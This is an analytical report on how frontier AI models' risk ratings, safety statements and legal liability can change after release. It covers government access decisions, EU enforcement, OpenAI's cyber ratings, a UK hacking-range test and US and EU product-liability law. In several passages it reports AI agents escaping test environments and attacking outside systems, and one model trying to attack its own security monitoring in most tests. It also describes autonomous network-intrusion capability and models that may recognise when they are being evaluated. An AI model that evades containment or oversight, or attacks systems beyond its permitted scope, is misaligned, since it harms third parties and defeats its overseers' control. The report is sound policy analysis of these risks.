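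On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, four days before it cleared Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards. That sequence makes sense if officials cared more about who used a model than about what it could do. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners.

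The episode showed that a government can quickly reverse a model's status when it has no set procedure to follow, but companies cannot predict when this will happen. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, saw in the episode "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as CyberScoop reported. Anthropic had objected to the standard that the government applied, according to Fortune (2026), and later called for a transparent process that treats all frontier developers equally.

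Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these, since weaker models could do the same. A shared scale might have led to a milder response in June. But the companies drafting it also sell the models it would cover, so a government would probably want to check the scores itself. The scale also covers only jailbreaks, so it would not apply if a better harness made a model much more capable at tasks its safeguards already allowed.

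### The EU's first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, the month it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* dates to the weekend of 29 August.

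The requests followed security incidents over the summer. In mid-July, an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

In one set of requests, on safety and security, the AI Office asked about independent evaluations, protection against physical, human and AI-related threats, and how providers monitor models already on the market. The EU Code also requires signatories to do this monitoring. Mondaq reports that a second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced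 models.

A request for information is an early step and does not mean a company has broken the law. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. It can even require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

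The AI Office prefers to start with what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers when these are not enough. A provider might therefore reassess or restrict a released model after a conversation that outsiders never hear about.

The requests do not move any model into or out of the systemic-risk class. The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to designation, had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The requests also do not show whether the panel has issued an alert, whether the Commission has designated a model, or whether it has published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. A dated list would be the easiest way for outsiders to see a model enter or leave the class.

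### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Companies can change their own risk ratings without government action. OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, which has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

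OpenAI changed its assessment of GPT-6 Astra before releasing the model to the public. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met it, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI released Astra two days later and repeated the rating in its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra gives that model the same rating.

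The evidence came from benchmarks and expert testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. On this test, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, used far fewer tokens, and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

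*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, compared Astra with Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of tasks on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite".

In response to the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened its safeguards, and initially limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. If it had reached the same conclusion in October, it would have had to take those features away from customers who were already using them.

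### The UK institute's December test

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published independent evidence about both models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network built to test whether a model can find its own way in. Unlike most such exercises, it had no weakness planted by its designers.

AISI spent five months on the network, with help from the US security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The network represented a firm doing sensitive commercial research and had three separately managed groups of Windows machines, for corporate work, administration and research. Its defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks. The models started on a computer with network access but no login details for the company's systems.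 AISI told them, without giving hints, to recover the password hash of the research network's main administrator. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can use to log in.

Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of successful runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) the typical time and cost:

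| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in 20, so twelve successes do not prove that a model always succeeds, but the difference from Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

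Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. One of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was also off because it did not work well in the simulation. A routing error let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines exposed to the outside. Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the error alone cannot explain the result.

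Other conditions may have held the models back, since better scaffolding, a larger budget or expert guidance could have improved the results. AISI therefore described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models' skill in this kind of network, but it would be a poor forecast of how often the public versions could break into a real company, where an attacker would face the models' safeguards and perhaps a security team. The National Cyber Security Centre's Peter Haigh similarly warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

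The result supports OpenAI's rating, particularly the condition about new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. Both models started with only a goal, formed and tested their own theories about the network, and built tools as they went. But because of the routing error, they did not have to carry out the whole attack from outside. The test is also weaker evidence of whether they can find unknown flaws in many real critical systems, since it used one simulated network. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for about three months by then, and the new evidence gave OpenAI no reason to lower its rating.

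### Tests and ratings after release

Developers and outside testers retest models after release. OpenAI retested GPT-5.6 Sol after the Hugging Face incident. *Path to Astra* reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra article gives a figure of 48%, which may come from a different version of the test. Neither figure would necessarily affect Sol's capability rating, because the test measures conduct. On 7 August, about three weeks after the incident, OpenAI still said Sol had been assessed at the High level.

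Further training can also prompt a new test. In its first evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, in April, AISI found that the model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. A newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily explain that difference. The newer checkpoint also solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which is a stronger sign of progress because no earlier model had solved it.

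It is less clear when a company has to repeat such tests on an older model. OpenAI's six-monthly commitment concerns its reports to the AI Office. Anthropic promised in June to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the US government about them and share its new safeguards for testing. Google is helping to draft the jailbreak scale. None of these commitments requires a company to measure every released model's capabilities again when testing methods improve.

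These examples also don't settle whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has ever raised or lowered a model's rating after release. A company can add new evidence to its published documents without changing the rating. OpenAI (2026) noted in the change log of its GPT-6 Astra system card on 22 September, 19 days after release, that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. OpenAI announced no change to the cyber rating in either entry, but readers can use the log to see when it published each piece of evidence.

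## Can a safety statement that was true at release become misleading later?

A safety statement can become misleading after release, most clearly when the developer repeats it after learning that it gives a false picture of the model. A later discovery alone does not make an honest and careful statement unlawful. No general rule of US law requires developers to update model cards, but a developer that leaves an outdated card in use could still face several kinds of legal claim.

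Suppose a large developer in California releases a model in March. The developer reports in its model card, a document much like a system card, that testing found no meaningful help with making a biological weapon. In September, its researchers try a better elicitation method on the same weights and find that the model can solve some practical problems that would otherwise stop a novice. The developer keeps selling the model and leaves the card online unchanged.

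### Four claims about one sentence

Someone who sues over the card could make four different claims, and the September result helps some of them much more than others:

| Claim | Date that matters | What the September result adds |
|---|---|---|
| The statement was false when the developer made it | March | A lot if the sentence is about the model, little if it is only about the tests |
| The developer had no reasonable basis for it | March | Proof that the tests missed something, which careful tests can also do |
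| The developer repeated it after learning better | September onwards | Proof of what the developer knew |
| The developer had a duty to update it | September onwards | A reason to update, if the law imposes such a duty |

Whether the statement was false depends on its wording. "Testing found no meaningful help" describes the test results, and it stays true as long as the developer reported them accurately. "The model gives no meaningful help" is a claim about the model itself, and the September result suggests it was already false in March, because the weights have not changed since. However, many readers would infer the second statement from the first, since they want to know whether the model is dangerous. Courts consider what a statement implies as well as its literal meaning, so the narrower wording helps the developer without fully protecting it.

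Whether the developer had a reasonable basis depends on what good testers could have done in March. If the better method only appeared in August, the developer is hardly at fault for not using it. The case against the developer is much stronger if the method was already standard and the developer skipped it to save time. A developer that tested only with a small token budget would also have trouble explaining that choice, because McFadyen and colleagues measured gains on security tasks at larger budgets.

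### What SB 53 prohibits

California's SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own safety framework.

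Late in the process, legislators added an exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", as quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis.

The exception most naturally refers to the day the developer made the statement. If its staff believed the card in March and had sensible grounds for it, the exception still applies after the September result. That result can be evidence about March, for instance if it leads investigators to an old email in which a tester complained that the biology tests were too easy. The statement must have been reasonable as well as made in good faith, so a developer that sincerely trusted a careless test would not qualify.

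It is less clear whether a developer keeps "making" a statement by leaving it online. The developer could argue that it made the statement only on the day it published the card, and that it is now just leaving a required record in place, since the card also serves as its transparency report under SB 53. The Attorney General could reply that people who open the card in October read it as a description of a model on sale in October, and that the developer could have added a one-line note.

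The developer probably has the better argument if the card is clearly dated and the company neither edits nor cites it afterward. Its position is much worse if it links to the card from a new sales page, or if a spokesperson answers a question about biological weapons in October by citing the March result. Either is a new statement, and the developer would have to show that it was honest and reasonable when it was made.

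The claim could also fail if the card's error doesn't concern catastrophic risk. For biological weapons, the California Legislature's definition of catastrophic risk requires "expert-level assistance". Advice that saves a novice a few days of reading might be "meaningful help", making the card wrong, without being expert-level assistance. The Attorney General would then struggle to show that the card was materially misleading about catastrophic risk.

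### Deception in consumer-protection law

Consumer-protection law covers a much wider range of statements than SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, set out its test in a 1983 policy statement. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. State laws differ in detail but are mostly similar.

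A false safety statement can therefore be deceptive even if the developer believed it. If the developer wrote in March that the model could not help with biological weapons, and it could, sincere belief would not be a complete defence, though it might be under SB 53. Knowledge can still affect the penalty. Florida, for example, allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*.

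The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. A company that refers to tests must have at least the evidence it implies. The evidence is again judged as of March, so a developer could not defend a guess by running proper tests in September and finding that it had been right. A developer with solid evidence in March had a reasonable basis then, even if better evidence later overturned it.

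From September, each new use of the claim is a legal risk for the developer. If a customer reads the card and buys access in November, the developer already knows that the claim gives the wrong impression. This is deceptive under consumer law even without a separate duty to update, because the developer is selling the product with a claim it knows to be misleading, or leaving out a fact that buyers need to understand the claim.

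Materiality is a serious obstacle, though, because few people who choose a chatbot for homework or recipes compare products on biological weapons risk. A hospital or government agency might, particularly if its purchasing rules cover model safety, so a state would have a stronger case if it could identify such customers. SB 53 avoids part of this difficulty because its ban isn't limited to statements that influence a purchase.

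California's Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations could match SB 53's $1 million. In a 2022 case about pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual marketing communications as separate violations. If a court similarly counted each customer's copy of a model card, the penalties could be very large.

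### Correcting and updating in securities law

Securities law has the most developed rules on what a company must do about an old statement. Courts distinguish a duty to correct from a duty to update. *Duties to Correct and Update* (Mendelsohn and Brush, 2015) explains that the first may arise if a statement was materially false when the company made it, and the second may arise if new developments have since made it false.

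The leading case on updating statements is *Backman v. Polaroid Corporation* (1990), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Polaroid had told shareholders in 1978 that Polavision, its instant home-movie system, was reducing earnings. Investors argued that it should also have disclosed how badly the product was doing. Three of the court's judges first ruled for the investors, finding that Polaroid had failed to update its statement, but the full court reversed the ruling.

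In *Backman v. Polaroid*, the full court said that silence "absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". Irving Backman, one of the investors, had testified at trial that failing to disclose something was just as improper as providing false information. In a later case, Capri Optics, the First Circuit explained that under this ruling a company need not reveal information merely because it is material, or expand on what it has said, unless leaving something out makes its words misleading. But the *Backman* court left room for an exception. A statement that was correct when the company made it may need a further disclosure if it clearly invited people to rely on it in future.

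The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, took a stricter view in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), in which an investor complained about an engine maker's statements on warranty costs. The court accepted that a company has a duty to correct a historical statement it had believed if later information shows the statement was untrue when made, but rejected a duty to update a prediction that later events made inaccurate. According to Mendelsohn and Brush, many other courts will consider a duty to update if a statement remains "alive" in the minds of reasonable investors.

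In the model-card example, whether the developer has to correct the card depends on what the developer claimed in it. If the developer wrote that the model gives no meaningful help, the September result seems to be a reason to correct that statement, because the weights already had the ability in March. Even the Seventh Circuit's approach could then require a correction. If the developer reported only what its tests found, the statement is still true as a record of those tests, and there is nothing to correct. The investor would then have to argue that the card invited continued reliance.

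Mendelsohn and Brush also write that courts are less willing to require a correction if the original statement was vague or the new information is unreliable. Both points would help the developer. "Meaningful help" is vague unless the card explains how the developer measured it, and one promising run in September may turn out to be an error. The developer would therefore have a good reason to repeat the test before changing the card, but not to delay repeating it.

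Companies often express safety conclusions as opinions, such as "we believe the model does not materially increase the risk of biological attacks". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

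A reader of the March card would probably assume that people who understood biology had designed the tests. If the developer had not consulted a biologist, or if an outside evaluator had strongly disagreed with the conclusion, omitting that fact could make the opinion misleading. The September result alone would not make it misleading. *Omnicare* concerned the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public, and courts judge the truth of that document as of the day it takes effect.

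In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company had not discussed an international fuel rule that threatened its oil-storage business. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that saying nothing on a subject, a "pure omission", cannot support a claim under the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. A half-truth can support one, because the missing fact makes something the company did say misleading.

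A developer that had never published anything about biological weapons could rely on *Macquarie* if an investor sued over its silence in September. The developer in the example has said something about them, so an investor could argue that its card has become a half-truth. This difference seems to reward companies for saying nothing, though SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risk at release.

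### Where the comparison with company accounts fails

Some AI companies are now directly subject to these rules because their shares are publicly traded. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq that November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years, and OpenAI is reportedly considering a listing in 2027 (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). If a false statement in a model card affects a listed company's share price, shareholders can try to sue over it.

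For everyone else, securities law is only an analogy. It protects people who buy and sell securities. A customer who relied on the March card has not bought shares, and someone injured in an attack probably never read the card. The main anti-fraud rule also requires proof that the company acted knowingly or at least recklessly.

The line between correcting and updating is also harder to draw for an AI model than for a set of accounts. A company's first-quarter revenue is fixed, so if the company misreported it, the report was wrong from the start. A model's abilities depend partly on the methods and tools people use with it. If the September method uses software that did not exist in March, the developer could say that nobody could have elicited the ability at release, so its statement was accurate then and has since become outdated. A plaintiff would say that the model's weights contained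 the ability all along. The Seventh Circuit would require a correction only if it accepted the plaintiff's view.

Listed companies in the United States publish new accounts every three months, so investors know that each set of figures covers a particular period and can look for newer ones. A model card may remain the developer's main safety document for as long as the model is on sale. It is therefore more reasonable to rely on an old model card than on old accounts, which is perhaps the best argument for a stronger duty to update than the one in securities law.

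Developers have one good reason to be cautious about publishing detailed corrections. A corrected revenue figure helps investors and harms nobody else, but a detailed correction about biological weapons could tell an attacker which model to use and how. The developer can reduce this danger by fixing its safeguards first and leaving out the method. In the meantime, it can remove the old statement or add a note to it.

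### The 2026 lawsuits over safety claims

Courts have not yet decided a case like the model-card example. The closest disputes concern OpenAI's broader assurances about its products and testing.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 for presenting ChatGPT as safe and reliable. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) treats OpenAI's website as a continuing statement. It introduces a passage on the company's safety mission with the words "To this day, OpenAI represents", and its footnotes record that the state's lawyers opened the page on the day they filed the suit. It also notes that OpenAI has since changed how it describes ChatGPT's memory feature. A company that edits a page can therefore still have the old wording used as evidence against it, along with the new.

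Eight more states, including Iowa, Arizona and Idaho, filed separate suits on 14 October. They want civil penalties and orders that would stop OpenAI from making misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They also want to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

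The states allege, among other things, that OpenAI misled users into believing that ChatGPT had undergone adequate safety testing. To prove this, they would have to show what testing OpenAI had done when it gave those assurances. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that some allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The states reply that new safeguards do not prove that the product is now safe enough. Even if it is, later improvements would not make an earlier false statement true, though they could weaken the case for a court order governing OpenAI's future conduct. OpenAI said that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

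California's suit of 16 November is more relevant to what a developer must do when its own evidence contradicts what it has said. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.

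The state's best claim depends on whether OpenAI staff ignored the signs or missed them. If they ignored them, the company had reason to know that any later assurance was wrong. If they missed them, the state would do better to argue that OpenAI had no reasonable basis for promising constant oversight. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, which fits the second claim better. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

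California brought its case against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The state did not build the case around SB 53, which legislators wrote for companies like OpenAI. One likely reason is that the Unfair Competition Law has no exception for good faith and no threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The older law also covers "unlawful" practices, so the state could probably use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under it.

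The other 2026 suits against AI companies likewise rest mainly on general laws, so a later case would have to settle what SB 53's good-faith exception means. By mid-November, no court had ruled in any of the suits on whether the safety claims were misleading. Florida was still waiting for a decision on its September request to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

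### How a warning can prove that a company knew

On 12 November a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, basing their case on company leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI rather than on assurances of safety. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the warnings were correct and that continuing to build the technology despite them is an unfair business practice. The plaintiffs want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models.

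A dated warning is useful evidence because it stops a company from claiming later that nobody could have foreseen the danger. But it proves knowledge only of the risk it describes, and only from its date onward. The nonprofits quote Altman's view that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He published it in February 2015, months before OpenAI announced its founding. It shows that he took the general danger seriously, but it is very weak evidence of what OpenAI knew about any particular model.

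Other warnings are much closer to the model-card example. Anthropic told investors that models may be aware of its evaluations, and that this possibility creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It also warned that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed" (quoted in *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, The New Republic, 2026).

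Suppose the developer in the example had published both warnings in January. A plaintiff could argue that it knew its tests might miss dangerous abilities and should have mentioned this in March, next to the reassuring result. The developer could respond that the same warnings had told the public that tests have limits. This defence would be weaker if the warnings were in a 400-page filing for investors and the reassuring sentence was on the product page.

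Neither warning would show that the developer knew this model could help with biological weapons. An internal message from February about the weapons tests missing obvious abilities would be far more damaging. The September result would also be far more damaging in any dispute about what the developer said in October.

Timing also limits what OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face attack can prove. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls. Because OpenAI wrote this after the attack, it cannot by itself prove what the company knew beforehand. It would be strong evidence of knowledge if something similar happened again.

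A warning can also become misleading. In cases involving Alphabet (2021) and Facebook (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a company may mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. The developer in the example would have the same problem if it told investors in October that its models "might" turn out to have dangerous abilities that its tests had missed, because by then it knew that one of them did.

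Companies may stop giving warnings if those warnings can be used as evidence against them, and this may be especially true of executives who speculate in interviews. But a company that suppresses its doubts takes a different legal risk, because plaintiffs can obtain internal documents and compare them with its public assurances. In its case against OpenAI, California alleges that the company warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate. A company in that position would have reduced its legal risk more by omitting the assurance than by omitting the warning.

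### What a date and a test description change

A developer can reduce the risk of misleading anyone by stating when it tested the model, how it tested it and what the tests could have missed. The wording in March affects what a plaintiff can argue in September:

| What the developer writes in March | Position after the September result |
|---|---|
| "The model cannot help with biological weapons." | Probably false from the start, and the easiest version to challenge |
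| "We believe the model gives no meaningful help." | Defensible if the belief was sincere and the developer left out nothing important about how it reached it |
| "Testing found no meaningful help." | Literally true, but open to the argument that readers took it as a claim about the model |
| "In tests on 3 March, without fine-tuning or web access, we found no meaningful help. Better methods may find more." | Accurate about March and hard to challenge unless the developer already knew more or keeps using it as current evidence |

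The last version lets readers judge the result for themselves. A biologist can see that nobody tried fine-tuning, and a customer can see that the test is six months old. The developer can also explain the September finding more easily by pointing to what it did differently.

These details do not protect a developer that hides them. Under the FTC's approach, small print generally does not correct a headline that gives the opposite impression. If a developer advertises a model as "safe by design" on its sales page but puts the limits on page 140 of the card, a court will probably give more weight to the sales page.

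A date also doesn't account for what the developer learns afterwards. Readers can tell from "as of March" that the evidence is old, but many will assume that the company would have told them if something had changed. The caveat that better methods "may" find more also becomes a problem in September, because better methods have now found more. The developer can fix both problems by adding a dated note saying that later testing found the model gives some help with biological weapons and that the March result is no longer its current assessment. OpenAI already adds dated entries to the change log of its GPT-6 Astra system card, so the format is not new.

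Adding a note is better than quietly rewriting the March sentence. A developer that deletes the original loses its best evidence that it described the March tests honestly, and it may seem to be hiding something. Keeping the old result beside the new one lets a court see what the developer knew on each date. A plaintiff could use the note to prove that the developer knew of the danger from September, but the test records would probably prove that anyway.

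Developers could take precision too far. A card that reported only one score, from one set of questions on one day, would be almost impossible to prove false, but it would tell readers little about whether the model was dangerous. It might also fail to satisfy SB 53, which requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, not just their test scores. That requires drawing a conclusion from the tests, and a plaintiff can challenge the conclusion even if every score is correct.

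## Which date counts when a court judges whether a model was defective?

Someone injured by a model can sue over the product itself, whatever the company said about it. In the EU, the date that matters will depend on whether the company can still change the model. If it can, a court may hold the company to what people have learned since release. Otherwise, the court will look mainly at the day the company lost that control. US courts usually judge a product's design as of the day of sale, but a seller that later learns of a serious danger may have to warn its customers.

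### What the new EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, requires manufacturers to compensate people for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December, which would have left products released on 9 December under neither directive, until a correction in May 2026 changed the date. Models already on sale, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, stay under the older rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

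The 1985 directive did not mention software, but the new definition of a product includes it. Under Recital 13 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information, which under the recital includes e-books and "mere source code", is not a product.

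The argument that a file of weights is also just information looks weak, because a computer runs the weights, and the recital gives damage from running software as a reason for covering software. A model inside an app is probably at least a component of the app, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage: death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. A hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of a cyberattack, though an injured patient might have a claim. The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so other claims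 depend largely on national law.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into their own laws, and several will probably be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as finished. Twelve other states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had shown no public progress. Germany followed on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). At least four states have therefore finished, and the Netherlands and Slovakia, whose bills were already in parliament, may have too. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although its government still expected to meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

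If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state.

### Release or the end of control

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people will foreseeably use the product and whether it can keep learning. They must also consider the date the product came onto the market or, if the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, the date that control ends.

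Under European Union law, a manufacturer has control of a product as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through someone else. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can replace it overnight, so it keeps control until it retires the model. Article 7 does not specify which date applies if an injury happens before then. Presumably a court would use the date of the injury, since it would be odd to judge a product by expectations that arose only later.

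It is less clear when a company loses control of weights that people can download. The definition of control requires only the ability to supply an update, and the company can usually publish a corrected version on the same download page. A developer that maintains an open-weight model could therefore keep control for years. This reading is closest to the words of the definition, and recital 19 supports it. Control could also be read as ending at release, because the company cannot reach the copies on other people's computers. No court has yet had to decide which reading is correct.

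A better product does not by itself make an older one defective. If a rival releases a safer model in 2028, a model from 2027 may still provide the safety that people can expect of it. The test for high-impact capabilities, by contrast, depends directly on what the best models can do.

### Defences that depend on time

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. This defence is hard to use for a hidden danger in an unchanged model, because the weights were the same on release day. The company could reply that the model became dangerous only when somebody invented a new tool for it.

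Under Article 11(2), a manufacturer loses the defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update necessary for safety. Under recital 51, this creates no duty to provide updates, so a company may stop supporting a model. But while it keeps control of the model, it may have to compensate people whom the missing update would have protected. The recital includes an exception for cases where installing the update is beyond the company's control, for example because the owner ignores it.

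Under the second defence, the company must prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so the company cannot defend itself by showing that its staff had not read an important paper. A rival's secret test results would probably not count, because the company had no access to them.

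Lawyers will probably argue about the word "or" in this defence. Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge at release "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A company could say it need only show that the defect was undiscoverable at release, even if researchers found it a year later. Recital 52 supports a stricter reading, since it mentions only the period of control. That reading also makes more sense for a hosted model, because otherwise a company could read about a danger, leave the model unchanged and still use the defence against people hurt afterwards.

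The defence also does not excuse a company for testing too little. A problem was still discoverable if an existing method would have revealed it, even if that method took three weeks and a large computing budget.

Member states that already exclude the state-of-knowledge defence may continue to do so, and others may exclude it for specific categories of products if this is proportionate and serves the public interest. Reed Smith found that Finland will keep its general exclusion, while Germany keeps the defence except for genetically engineered products. A company could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same model, even if the scientific evidence were the same.

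### Evidence and time limits

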